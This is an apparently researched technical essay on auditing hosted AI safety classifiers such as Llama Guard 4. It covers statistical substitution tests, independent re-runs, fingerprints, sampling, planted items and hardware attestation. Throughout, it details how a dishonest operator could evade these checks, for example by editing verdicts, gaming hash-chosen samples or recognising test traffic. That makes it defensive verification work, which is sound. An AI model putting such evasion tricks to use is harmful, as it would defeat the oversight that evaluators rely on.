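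For example, the three may all buy access from one wholesaler, or they may all have switched off the model's reasoning step. Either would change the answers, even if none of the three knowingly sold a different model.

Quantisation creates the opposite problem, because tests often miss it. Zhu and colleagues' method sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once and to a trusted copy of the model 100 times. It then ranks the endpoint's answer among the trusted ones by how predictable its wording is under the trusted model. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers scored the test by its detection rate, averaged over every possible share of requests answered by a substitute model. The scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models. They were 0.05 for 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, which is what guessing would score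 at a 5% false-alarm rate. Zhu and colleagues also cite Cai and colleagues' finding that a program trained to recognise models by their writing failed to identify quantised copies.

An operator who runs Llama Guard 4 at 8 bits to save memory would therefore probably pass. This may not matter much if few verdicts change, but this kind of test can't show how many change.

### Comparing two sets of verdicts

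Gao and colleagues' method is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions where the characters match. Let P be the reference model, Q the endpoint and k the number of matches. The distance between them is

D = E[k within P] + E[k within Q] − 2 E[k between P and Q],

where E means the average over pairs of answers. If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and D is close to zero. To decide whether D is too large to be chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recomputes it. If fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the endpoint fails.

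This works well for chat models because a long answer contains a lot of information. With 250 answers from each side, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. A classifier's verdict has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. For example, if only 2% of verdicts are "unsafe", the average verdict carries about 0.14 bits.

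Gao and colleagues warn that reducing each answer to a pass or a fail weakens the test, since two different models can pass equally often. With verdicts there is nothing else to compare. If k is 1 when two verdicts match and 0 when they don't, and the evaluator pools all the items, the formula reduces to

D = 2(p − q)²,

where p and q are the two flag rates. The test has become a comparison of two percentages.

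Suppose Llama Guard 4 flags 2.0% of a large pool of responses and the operator's actual classifier flags 2.5%. The evaluator has verdicts from each on separate random samples of n responses. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between the two rates, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

| Responses per sample | Difference | Standard error | Difference / SE | Chance of detection at the 5% level |
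|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 0.66 points | 0.75 | about 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.21 points | 2.4 | about 66% |

Even with 10,000 responses in each sample, the evaluator would miss this substitution a third of the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about 14,000 responses per sample. If the operator sends only a fifth of the traffic to the other classifier, the difference shrinks to 0.1 points and the evaluator needs more than 300,000 responses per sample.

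An evaluator can do better by choosing the items. Most responses are obviously safe, and nearly any classifier will label them safe. Classifiers disagree more on borderline responses, so each verdict provides closer to a full bit of information. Category codes help too, since two classifiers may both flag a response but assign it to different hazard categories. If the classifier takes its policy as input, the evaluator can also write new policies and see how the verdicts change.

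### Item-by-item disagreement and scores

Two classifiers can have the same flag rate and still flag different responses. Suppose each flags 200 of the same 10,000 responses, but only 120 responses are flagged by both. Their flag rates are both 2.0%, which doesn't show that they differ on 160 verdicts. They agree on 98.4% of responses, but two programs that each flagged 2% at random would agree on about 96%. The overlap among flagged responses is a more useful measure. Of the 280 responses flagged by at least one classifier, only 43% were flagged by both.

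Zhang and colleagues found a similar coincidence with chat models. LLMmap had matched one reseller's GPT-4o mini to Qwen2.5-7B, so they ran both models on two public tests. On hard science questions, Qwen got 42.9% right and GPT-4o mini 44.6%, close enough for either to pass as the other. On competition mathematics, Qwen got 3.3% and GPT-4o mini 14.4%.

The evaluator should send the same items to the operator and to a trusted copy of the classifier, then compare the verdicts one by one. Suppose the trusted copy flags 200 of 10,000 items (2.0%) and the operator's classifier flags those 200 plus 50 more (2.5%). All 50 disagreements go in the same direction, which is about seven standard errors from an even split. Once the evaluator has the trusted copy's verdicts, it can also plant those items in a real batch as a test.

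Comparing scores reveals much smaller differences than comparing verdicts. A response that scores 0.03 with one classifier and 0.11 with another is "safe" in both cases. As an invented example, suppose quantisation raises the scores of borderline items by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between items. On 100 items, the average shift has a standard error of 0.05 / √100 = 0.005, so the evaluator would see a shift of four standard errors. With verdicts alone, the evaluator would see a change only in the items whose scores crossed 0.5. Scores also vary slightly between machines that run the claimed classifier, so the evaluator needs to know how large those differences usually are.

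Scores also expose a changed threshold. If the operator labels a response "unsafe" and reports a score of 0.3, the threshold can't be 0.5.

Llama Guard 4 doesn't output a score, but the host's software can return the log-probability of each token it generates, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The evaluator can turn the log-probability of "unsafe" into a score. Some hosts don't return log-probabilities. Withholding them is one of the evasions that Cai and colleagues analysed, but a host may also have innocent reasons. If the host allows random sampling, the evaluator can send a borderline item 50 times and count the "unsafe" verdicts, which estimates the probability of that verdict to within about 7 percentage points.

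### Timing the hardware

The evaluator can also test the machine itself. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents four tests for a GPU whose owner may be dishonest. In each, a challenger sends a puzzle containing a nonce and times the reply.

One puzzle requires a search that thousands of GPU threads can share. Another consists of steps that the GPU has to do one after another, so extra threads don't help. A third requires multiplying large matrices, which is most of the work in running a language model and is slow on a machine without specialised circuits for it. The challenger can check both the time and, with little computation, the result of the multiplication. The last puzzle tests whether data is in the GPU's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer. The challenger repeats the puzzles, averages the times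 and compares the average with a limit. Monfared and colleagues also studied how the times change when the GPU is busy with other work, such as running a language model.

Response-time measurements have been described as "heuristic indicators of usage", not as proofs. A quick, correct reply is decent evidence that the operator had access to a sufficiently fast GPU at that moment. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the operator lacked one, because a fast machine can wait before answering. Two GPUs of the same model take about the same time, so timing can at best identify the class of GPU, not the individual machine.

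These tests can catch an implausible claim, but they can't identify the classifier. For example, if an operator says the classifier ran at 16 bits, the tests could show that the GPU has too little memory for the classifier's 24 gigabytes of weights. They can't distinguish Llama Guard 4 from a fine-tuned copy that gives different verdicts, because both have the same size and do the same amount of arithmetic. The operator could also answer the puzzles on one GPU and run the classifier on another.

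### Last month's capture and today's test

All of these tests measure the endpoint at the time of the test, but the evaluator usually wants to know about a capture that already exists. Zhang and colleagues caution that passing during one measurement window doesn't establish that an endpoint stays consistent afterwards. Passing also doesn't establish how the endpoint behaved before the window. An operator who passes every test today may have made the capture last month with Llama Guard 3 and upgraded since. Similarly, a failure today may come from an update made after an honest run. Testing is impossible if the service has closed, as four of the 17 in Zhang and colleagues' study had by the time they wrote it up.

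If the operator rarely changes the system, passing the test today is some evidence about what the machine ran last month. It is no evidence that the verdicts are unedited, because the dishonest operator in the running example would also have passed the test on the day of the run.

The operator may also recognise the test and run the genuine model only for that test, as Cai and colleagues describe. Researchers try to prevent this by making their questions look ordinary. Zhu and colleagues use real user prompts and send each one only once, and Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each model. Neither team claims to have solved the problem. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their test against an operator who knows how it works, and Fang and colleagues say theirs offers no security against an operator who recognises every question.

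A safety evaluation is harder to disguise in one way, because 10,000 responses to harmful requests from a single account look like an evaluation whatever else is in the batch. If the operator responds by running the genuine classifier on the whole batch, the evaluator gets the right verdicts. But the same result would mislead a regulator who wants to know what the operator's ordinary customers get.

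## Running the classifier again independently

Re-running Llama Guard 4 on the 10,000 responses can expose the edit that a replay misses, because the 100 verdicts that the operator changed from "unsafe" to "safe" before signing will come out "unsafe" again. Unlike an outside test, a re-run checks the capture itself, and it still works after the operator has closed the service.

### What a re-run needs

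The evaluator needs the inputs, the exact weights, the prompt template with its list of hazard categories, the numerical precision, and the threshold or parsing rule. A mistake in any of these can look like cheating, but it often leaves a different pattern. A wrong template or precision shifts the scores of many items, while an operator who edits verdicts by hand reverses a few and leaves the rest unchanged. It therefore makes sense to start with about 20 items and check the settings if nearly all the scores are off.

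The evaluator should preferably use a machine it controls. A second hosted endpoint is easier, but then the evaluator is relying on the second company's word instead of the first's. If there is no alternative, the evaluator should send the second company the inputs without the first company's verdicts, because otherwise it could copy them. Cankaya's design for checking AI data centres includes this precaution, as described in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A fast but untrusted machine gets only the inputs, and a small trusted one compares its results with the operator's.

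### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines that run the same classifier with the same weights and settings can still give slightly different scores. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after most additions, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But if the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, the answer is −65,503, which the format can't store. The computer rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

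Running a classifier involves billions of such additions, and different GPUs do them in different orders. When Nvidia's Ampere chips multiply small blocks of numbers, they add the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight. The newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit while doing so. In another of Badash and colleagues' examples, the exact answer is 0.002. An A100 GPU returned 0.0020, and an L40S returned 0.

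The software can also affect the result. Hosts process several requests together in a batch, and the GPU may split up its sums differently for a batch of 8 than for a batch of 64. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect of batch size on embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. On a GPU, changing the batch size changed these numbers by up to about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit. Repeating a run with nothing changed gave identical numbers.

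Scores were much less stable in one 8-bit setup, shifting by up to 0.03 depending on the other texts in the batch. This software uses one rounding scale for the whole batch, so a single text with extreme values makes the rounding coarser for all the others. If an operator ran a classifier this way, a response's score could depend on what other customers sent at the same moment.

Some operations give different results from run to run even when nothing changes. In an atomic operation, thousands of GPU threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* tested several operations on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and found that matrix multiplications gave the same bits on every repeat and across two cards of the same model. The two atomic operations it tested varied by up to 0.008% between runs.

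### Scores and tolerances

These differences are usually too small to change a verdict, but a few items will score close enough to the threshold for the label to flip. If the threshold is 0.5, a response that scores 0.4996 on the operator's machine and 0.5004 on the evaluator's will get different labels, even though the scores are only 0.0008 apart. An evaluator can avoid false alarms like this by comparing scores within a tolerance instead of comparing labels.

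To set the tolerance, the evaluator can run the classifier on several honest setups and find the largest difference between their scores. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* similarly sets its tolerance for matrix products at three times the largest error it measured in correct results.

If the tolerance is 0.01, a dishonest operator can reverse a verdict without detection when the true score is within 0.01 of the threshold. The evaluator can count these items during the re-run. If there are 20 among the 10,000, reversing their verdicts can change the rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the evaluator can publish this margin next to the rate.

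With Llama Guard 4, the operator would have to save the log-probabilities. Even if the capture has only labels, the evaluator can compute scores in its own re-run and use them to judge each disagreement. If the operator reported "safe", rounding could plausibly explain an evaluator's score of 0.51 but not one of 0.97.

*DiFR* (2025) turns this comparison into a hypothesis test. The specification φ fixes the weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed. Under H₀, the operator followed φ and any discrepancy is harmless numerical noise. Under H₁, the operator deviated from φ, for example by using other weights, a lower precision or a different temperature. The verifier runs the specified model over each input together with the operator's output and computes a statistic S, which measures how far the output is from what φ predicts. As with the outside tests, a large S is evidence against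 H₀ but does not identify the deviation.

### Fingerprints of the computation

A verdict records very little of the classifier's computation, but an operator can save more of it as evidence. Saving all the activations (the intermediate values inside the model) would take far too much space, so *TOPLOC* (2025) compresses them into a fingerprint with a locality-sensitive hash. Unlike SHA-256, this hash still allows a match when the activations are nearly the same. The verifier runs the model again and checks its own activations against the fingerprint.

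The fingerprints take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, less than a thousandth of the space the raw activations would need. For 10,000 inputs of 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 81 megabytes. In *TOPLOC*'s experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, including across different GPUs. These results don't rule out rare errors. If the false-alarm rate were one in 1,000, the method would wrongly flag about ten of the classifier's 10,000 responses.

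Fingerprints could also help the evaluator find the cause of a disagreement. If the fingerprint matches but the verdict doesn't, somebody probably ran the right classifier and changed the label afterwards. If neither matches, the operator probably used a different model or different settings.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used this method while training a reasoning model on text generated on computers the organisers did not control. Validators checked the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than contributors could generate the text, and could save more time by checking only a random selection. Contributors didn't know which outputs the validators would check, and the project rewarded them for valid work and penalised them for invalid work.

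Most classifiers would not get this speed-up. A verifier can check a long generated text quickly because it processes all the tokens together, while the contributor had to generate them one after another. Llama Guard 4 processes perhaps 1,000 input tokens and generates only a few, so checking its verdict takes nearly as much work as producing it. A classifier that generates long reasoning before its verdict, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, would benefit more.

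### Bit-exact re-runs in 2026

Researchers have also tried to remove the numerical differences altogether, so that any mismatch means something was wrong. One way is to switch off the features that cause them, but Badash and colleagues say this often slows the computation significantly. They instead reproduce a GPU's rounding errors on an ordinary processor.

Nvidia doesn't publish all the details of its GPUs' arithmetic, so researchers worked them out with specially chosen inputs. For example, to find the order in which a GPU adds the results of many multiplications, they gave one group of results large values that cancel out and gave the others tiny values. If the GPU adds up the large group separately, the total is zero and the tiny values remain in the result. If it mixes the two, the tiny values are lost because the GPU keeps only a limited number of bits. Testing every possible group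 revealed the order. Other tests showed how many bits the GPU keeps and that it cuts off the rest instead of rounding to the nearest value.

The resulting simulator matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. Simulating the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. Badash and colleagues haven't yet built the simulator into a complete model, and they leave attention, a central part of modern language models, to future work.

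This method is so slow that it would only be practical for disputes over a few items. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, and reading 1,000 tokens takes about 12 trillion multiplications, the same number as in 175 of those large matrix products. At 50 seconds per product, checking one response would take nearly two and a half hours, and checking 300 would take one computer a month. The simulator isn't optimised, so these times could probably fall a lot.

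Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, has gone further with whole language models. He found that two widely used programs for running them, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers, already give deterministic results as long as they use no atomic operations. The results differ between setups, but an auditor who knows the setup can reproduce them exactly. His emulator reproduces them in software for several Nvidia GPUs, so the auditor doesn't need the same hardware. His MIRI paper describes the emulator as an unoptimised proof of concept, demonstrated on Qwen3 4B, a small chat model.

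Integer arithmetic avoids the problem, because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) presents a program that gives identical bits on ordinary processors and GPUs. In a test with SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects in images, the integer and floating-point versions marked the same pixels, although their raw values differed by up to 0.049. Near a threshold of 0.5, a shift of that size in a classifier's raw values would change the score by about 0.01. The integer version is therefore a slightly different classifier. An operator who adopts it can make future runs easy to check, but it can't exactly reproduce a capture from the floating-point version.

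For a classifier with two labels, a tolerance is usually enough. Exactness matters more to Cankaya because he wants to catch operators who hide data in the differences that a tolerance allows, or who secretly add work to a batch.

### How many items to re-run

An evaluator who doesn't want to repeat the whole run can take a random sample. If a share p of the items is wrong, a sample of n items contains at least one of them with probability

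P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the example, the dishonest operator's 100 altered verdicts are among the 9,800 items marked "safe", so p is 100/9,800, or about 1.02%. For a sample of 300 items, P is about 95%, and the sample would contain about three altered verdicts on average.

If all 300 match, the evaluator can rule out only that more than about 1% of the "safe" verdicts were altered, because a full match would have at most a 5% probability if 1% or more were. But 1% of 9,800 is 98 items. Together with the 200 that the operator reported, they would make the true rate nearly 3.0%, which is the rate the dishonest operator wanted to hide.

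| Items re-run | Chance of catching 100 altered verdicts | Chance of catching 10 altered verdicts | Largest altered share after a clean result (95% confidence) | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 10% | 2.95% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 64% | 0.30% | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.10% | 2.1% |

The formula assumes that the evaluator may draw the same item twice. Without repeats the chances are slightly better.

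To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the evaluator has to re-run about 3,000 items, nearly a third of the total. It may be as easy to re-run everything, which is a small job on a suitable GPU and gives an exact count instead of a bound. Sampling saves much more in a large, continuous service, because the required sample depends on p and hardly at all on the total. A sample of 3,000 items would also give a 0.1% bound for ten million verdicts.

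The evaluator can catch an edit by re-running fewer items if it samples where edits are likely. Suppose a small classifier on a laptop ranks the 9,800 "safe" responses by how harmful they seem, and 80 of the 100 altered ones are in the top 1,000. A random sample of 40 from those 1,000 has a 96% chance of including at least one altered response. If the sample shows no edits, that only bounds the rate of edits in the top 1,000, so the evaluator still needs a random sample from the rest to bound the overall rate. It should also re-run the 200 "unsafe" items, in case some of those are wrong too.

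A single mismatch doesn't prove that the operator cheated. Cankaya notes that it could also come from a random hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* cites studies of large computer fleets in which roughly one processor core in 1,000 returned wrong results without reporting an error. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how they will investigate a mismatch. For a classifier, a sensible first step would be to run the disputed item again on a third machine and look at the score.

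### Choosing the sample after the signature

The calculation holds only if the operator doesn't know which items the evaluator will check. An operator who knows the 300 in advance can give genuine verdicts on those and alter 100 others, and the chance of detection drops from 95% to zero. The operator should therefore sign the complete capture before the evaluator draws the sample.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* shows that a check can fail badly when the challenge is known beforehand. Its programs check a large matrix product by multiplying it by a random vector, which takes much less computation than recomputing the product. The archive included the seed that generates the vector so that readers could repeat the check offline. Someone who knows the vector can place errors where the multiplication cancels them out. In the experiment, a result with an error half the size of the correct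 output passed. The researchers then put the same error on four devices. All four results matched and passed, so using more devices didn't help catch the error.

To fix this, the researchers derived the vector from a hash of the claimed output. The operator then can't know the vector before settling on the output, and changing the output changes the vector. The new check rejected the false result on all four devices.

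The same remedy is less safe for a sample of 300 verdicts. If the hash of the capture determines the sample, the operator can keep changing a meaningless detail, such as the last digit of a timestamp, until the hash selects a sample with no altered verdicts. A random sample misses all 100 altered verdicts about 4.6% of the time, so the operator would need only about 22 attempts on average, which takes seconds. A safer method is for the evaluator to choose the sample after receiving the signed file. If readers might suspect the evaluator of choosing a convenient sample, it can use a public random number that nobody knew at the time of signing, such as the result of a later lottery draw.

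### Planted items

The evaluator can also run its own copy of the classifier on some responses before the operator's run, mix those responses into the batch, and compare the operator's verdicts on them with its own. It then removes them from the results so that they don't affect the rate.

A few planted items can be very effective at detecting edited verdicts. The operator in the example changed one in three "unsafe" verdicts (100 of 300). If the evaluator plants ten responses that Llama Guard 4 flags and the operator chooses which verdicts to edit at random, the chance that all ten remain unchanged is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. Ten planted items would detect the edits more reliably than a random sample of 300 "safe" verdicts, because the operator edits only the verdicts on responses that the classifier flags.

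The planted items have to resemble the ones the operator would want to change. An operator who edits only borderline cases will leave an obvious bomb recipe alone, so some of the planted responses should be borderline too. The planted responses should also come from the model under test and not be public, or the operator may recognise them.

The known verdicts must come from the classifier, not human reviewers, because Llama Guard 4 may well return "safe" for a response that people consider harmful.

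New planted items also provide some evidence of when the classifier ran. An operator that reuses verdicts from March has none for responses the evaluator wrote in June, so it has to obtain new ones. But it could run the classifier on only the new items and reuse the old verdicts for the rest.

### Two operators and a referee

An evaluator without a suitable machine can pay two operators to classify the same responses. If they disagree, a third party, the referee, settles the dispute. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation, and *Verde* (2025) adapts it to machine learning, mainly to training. Because training a model can take weeks, the referee questions both operators to find the step where their computations diverge and checks only that step. This works only if honest operators get exactly the same numbers, so *Verde* comes with a software library, RepOps, that makes the computation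 deterministic.

With a classifier, the referee's work is simpler because each verdict is a separate small computation. If one operator reports 200 "unsafe" responses and the other reports the same 200 plus 100 more, the referee only has to re-run the classifier on the disputed 100.

The method needs at least one honest operator. If both make the same false statement, there is no dispute for the referee to check. *Verde* therefore calls for operators who are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, which could happen if they used the same data centre. This is hard to ensure when companies resell each other's services. The operators could also make the same innocent mistake if both copied an outdated template from the same web page.

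### Captured network traffic

A re-run starts from a capture that the operator supplied. Cankaya's MIRI paper proposes combining re-runs with a record that the operator can't write. He designed the system for an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, in which each side wants to check what the other's AI data centres are doing. It would work as follows:

1. A small device on the network cable, called a tap, hashes all the data going in and out of a group of servers.
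2. The inspecting side receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random. The operator has to give the matching data to a set of isolated machines inside its own building.
4. These machines check the data against the hashes and run the model again. Each side has its own machine, and a result leaves the building only if the machines agree.

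If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different output, the two sides investigate, because the operator may have recorded the wrong settings, something may have broken, or the servers may have been doing something else.

This would prevent an operator from giving customers one set of verdicts and an auditor another. The re-run would also expose a script that alters verdicts before they reach the tap, because the altered verdicts would not match the re-run's. The evaluator in the example doesn't need a tap for its own batch, since it can keep a copy of everything it sends and receives. A tap would be much more useful to a regulator who wants to know what the operator's other customers get.

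The system would also show when a verdict left the servers, but it would be weaker evidence that the classifier ran at that moment, because a stored verdict would also pass through the tap and match the re-run. Cankaya suggests comparing the observed output with the hardware's capacity and sending timed questions about the contents of its memory. These checks could reveal servers that were idle or busy with something else.

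The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system, though parts of it have commercial precedents. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 network devices to copy and timestamp stock exchange traffic in Frankfurt. Cankaya expects the equipment would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically acceptable. The taps would also need guards or cameras to stop people from bypassing them.

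A serious objection is that exact re-runs are hard to sustain across a whole software stack. The auditor has to know the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model between GPUs, the batch sizes, and the versions of every library and custom kernel. Changing any of these may change the rounding. Network traffic is also hard to reproduce, because operating systems don't divide data into packets the same way each time.

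Cankaya answers that only the batch size changes while a model is serving requests, so an operator can record everything with little overhead, and that the operator can store the network traffic instead of reproducing it. This deals with the record-keeping, but someone still has to maintain an emulator for every combination of chip and software, and the existing one is far from supporting them all. The objection matters less for a safety classifier because the auditor can fall back on comparing scores within a tolerance.

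### The verdict claim and the execution claim

If the evaluator re-runs the classifier on all 10,000 responses and every verdict matches, that is very strong evidence for the verdict claim, because an operator who used a keyword filter or a different classifier would have had to reproduce Llama Guard 4's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

A match between the evaluator's verdicts and the operator's doesn't show when or where the operator ran the classifier. Verdicts that the operator saved in March and reused in June would match just as well as verdicts it computed in June, so the match isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. The operator could also have bought the verdicts from another company, or run the classifier for the first time after the evaluator announced an audit.

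Rounding errors can provide a little evidence about the machine. Cankaya describes them as a signature of the hardware and software used. If the capture contains full-precision scores, an exact match might therefore show that the scores came from a Hopper chip with a certain batch size. But two cards of the same model can produce identical bits, so the signature doesn't identify an individual machine. An operator could also reproduce the signature in software, as Cankaya's emulator does.

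*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* describes an attempt to confirm one GPU's record on a different GPU model after the original GPU had gone out of service. All 28 of the numerical properties checked were within tolerance, but the eight speed measurements could not be recovered because they depended on the original device.

If only the 2.0% matters, the evaluator could even publish its own verdicts after a full re-run and leave out the operator's. The verdict claim isn't enough in cases like these:

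- The responses contain confidential data, and the operator promised to process them only on a certain machine or in a certain country. The verdicts would be the same if the operator had sent the data elsewhere.
- The operator is supposed to screen each response before a user sees it. Running the classifier overnight on the day's responses would give the same verdicts, but too late to protect anyone.
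- A customer has paid for dedicated or certified hardware. A match doesn't show that the operator used it.

### Runs that nobody can repeat

Sometimes an independent re-run isn't possible. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that activation fingerprints and repeated runs work when the verifier has the weights, the full text that went into the model and the random seed, and that customers of a closed model never have these. The developer could repeat the run, but then the evaluator would be relying on the developer's word. A cryptographic proof could in principle avoid this without requiring the developer to reveal the weights.

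Even when the weights are public, the evaluator may not be allowed to share the inputs, because the prompts might describe how to make a pathogen or the responses might contain users' medical details. An auditor could still re-run the classifier at the evaluator's or operator's premises, as with Cankaya's isolated machines, and report only the number of mismatches. Outside readers would then have to trust the auditor.

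After a host stops serving an open classifier, anyone who kept the weights can still run it, but they may need the same software versions to match its scores closely. An evaluator who expects later questions should therefore archive the weights, template and software at the time of the run. Outsiders lose all access to a version of a closed classifier when its developer retires it, so the evaluator should finish any repeat tests before the announced retirement date.

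## How hardware can attest what it ran

Even a full re-run can't show when or where the operator produced the verdicts. Hardware attestation can help, because the processor signs a statement about the loaded software with a key that the operator isn't supposed to have. To get a false claim accepted, the operator has to either break the hardware's protection or exploit something the statement doesn't cover.

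The Internet Engineering Task Force's RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) architecture provides a common vocabulary for attestation. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) lists its fundamental roles as attester, verifier and relying party. In the example, the attester is the protected part of the operator's machine, and it produces a signed statement called evidence. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The evaluator can be both verifier and relying party, and so can a reader who wants to check the published 2.0%.

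Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a documentation page for the AI company's encrypted hosting service, describes two ways to check a machine. In the background-check model, a program on the customer's side challenges the machine and examines the evidence itself. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a service run by Intel, which returns a signed token valid for a few minutes. The customer checks the token and relies on Intel's service to examine the evidence. For a published safety result, the raw evidence is more useful than the token because readers can repeat the checks.

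### From startup to a signed report

SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is a feature of AMD's EPYC server processors. It protects a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system, from the host software that runs it. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the host never receives, and detects attempts by the host to tamper with that memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain the attestation procedure in detail. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops this kind of technology. For a classifier, the procedure would go as follows:

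1. The operator starts the VM. As the host loads the initial contents, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, hashes each block of memory. The final hash is the measurement.
2. The evaluator sends a nonce to the software in the VM.
3. The software asks the Secure Processor for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own choice, such as the nonce. The request is encrypted, so the host can't change those bytes.
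4. The Secure Processor puts the measurement, the 64 bytes, the firmware version and usually an identifier for the chip into a report of about one kilobyte, and signs it.
5. The verifier downloads the certificate for the chip's key from AMD, follows the signatures up to AMD's root key, and checks that AMD hasn't revoked the certificate.
6. The verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects and checks the other contents.

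The measurement is a hash chain. For an ordinary block i,

dᵢ = SHA-384(dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(blockᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ).

Each value depends on the one before, so changing a single byte, or loading the same blocks in another order, changes the final result.

The chip derives its signing key from its firmware version and a secret that AMD put into it during manufacture, so a firmware update gives it a new key. An attacker who steals the key of an old, faulty version shouldn't be able to sign as a newer one, so the verifier can set a minimum version and reject anything older. The verifier should also keep its own copy of AMD's root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a fake.

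A valid signature shows only that a genuine AMD chip made the report. The verifier still has to confirm that the 64 bytes match the expected value and that debugging is off, since debugging lets the host read and change the VM's memory.

### Where the expected measurement comes from

A measurement is a long number that someone must match to known software before it is useful. The verifier, or someone it trusts, can build the VM image from published source code and use an open tool called sev-snp-measure to compute the measurement the Secure Processor should report. This requires a reproducible build, one that produces exactly the same bytes every time. Asad and colleagues warn that a timestamp inside one program or an unpinned dependency is enough to change the result. Cohere says its image is open and reproducible, and it publishes the expected measurements in signed releases.

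*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), another paper from Confidential.ai, suggests attesting the build as well. Its tool compiles software inside a protected VM. It records the source version, the dependencies and the hashes of the resulting files in a document, then puts the document's hash into a 64-byte field of a signed report. A reader can check a signature and a few hashes instead of repeating the build. The tool's own image is reproducible, so the reader can find out which measurement to expect from it.

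Some software leaves part of this comparison to the user. According to documentation from Phala, whose tools run programs in Intel TEEs, its software kit verifies the signed report but doesn't check whether the operating-system image is the production or the development version. An evaluator who checked only the signature would not know which version was running, and a development image might let the operator log in and change files.

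Even a matching measurement only identifies the software. If the published code contains a line that changes every third "unsafe" to "safe", the attestation will still be genuine. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* likewise says that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. The program around the classifier can be short enough for an outsider to read, but the image also includes a Linux kernel, which few evaluators will want to audit.

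### Loaded software and computed verdicts

On SEV-SNP, the measurement typically covers the VM's firmware, the kernel and its settings, a small initial file system, and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover files that the VM reads from disk or downloads afterwards, which would normally include Llama Guard 4's weights because they are so large. So an operator could start the published image, pass the check, and then have the software load Llama Guard 3 instead.

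The same operator could also load the right weights, obtain a genuine report, and send it to the evaluator along with 10,000 verdicts from a keyword filter. The evaluator could not detect this from the report, because it contains no information about the verdicts.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2026) distinguishes remote attestation, which certifies what software is on a device, from proof of execution, which shows that a named function ran to completion on a given input and returned a given output. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, and a protected part of the device monitors the run and aborts it if anyone interferes. The protected part signs a token only after the function has finished, and the token covers the challenge, the code, the input and the output.

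The researchers built this for image classification on a microcontroller, where it added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. Their verifier has to reject results that somebody made up without running the function, and results from another device, another model, different code or an unfinished run. A verifier that checks only the loaded software could accept most of these.

### Putting the run into the report

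SEV-SNP doesn't monitor individual functions, so the measured software has to bind the run to the report itself:

1. It receives the evaluator's nonce and the 10,000 inputs before it classifies anything.
2. It copies the weights into protected memory, hashes them there, and stops if the hash differs from the one in its own code.
3. It puts each input into a fixed template, runs the classifier, and applies a fixed threshold or parsing rule.
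4. It computes R = SHA-512(nonce ‖ H(inputs) ‖ H(outputs)), where ‖ means joining values end to end and H is a hash, and requests a report with R as the 64 bytes.

SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes, so R fills the available space. The program includes the expected weight hash, the template and the threshold, and it has to be in the initial file system so that the measurement covers them. The verifier recomputes R from the nonce it sent and the capture it received. If the operator has changed one verdict in the capture, the result won't match the R in the report. The operator could start a modified program that requests a report on the altered verdicts, but that report would contain a different measurement.

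The program should copy the weights into the VM's private memory before hashing them, and use that copy. The host controls the disk, so if the program hashed the weights on disk and then read them again to load them, the host could supply a different file the second time. Asad and colleagues recommend the same precaution for messages from the host.

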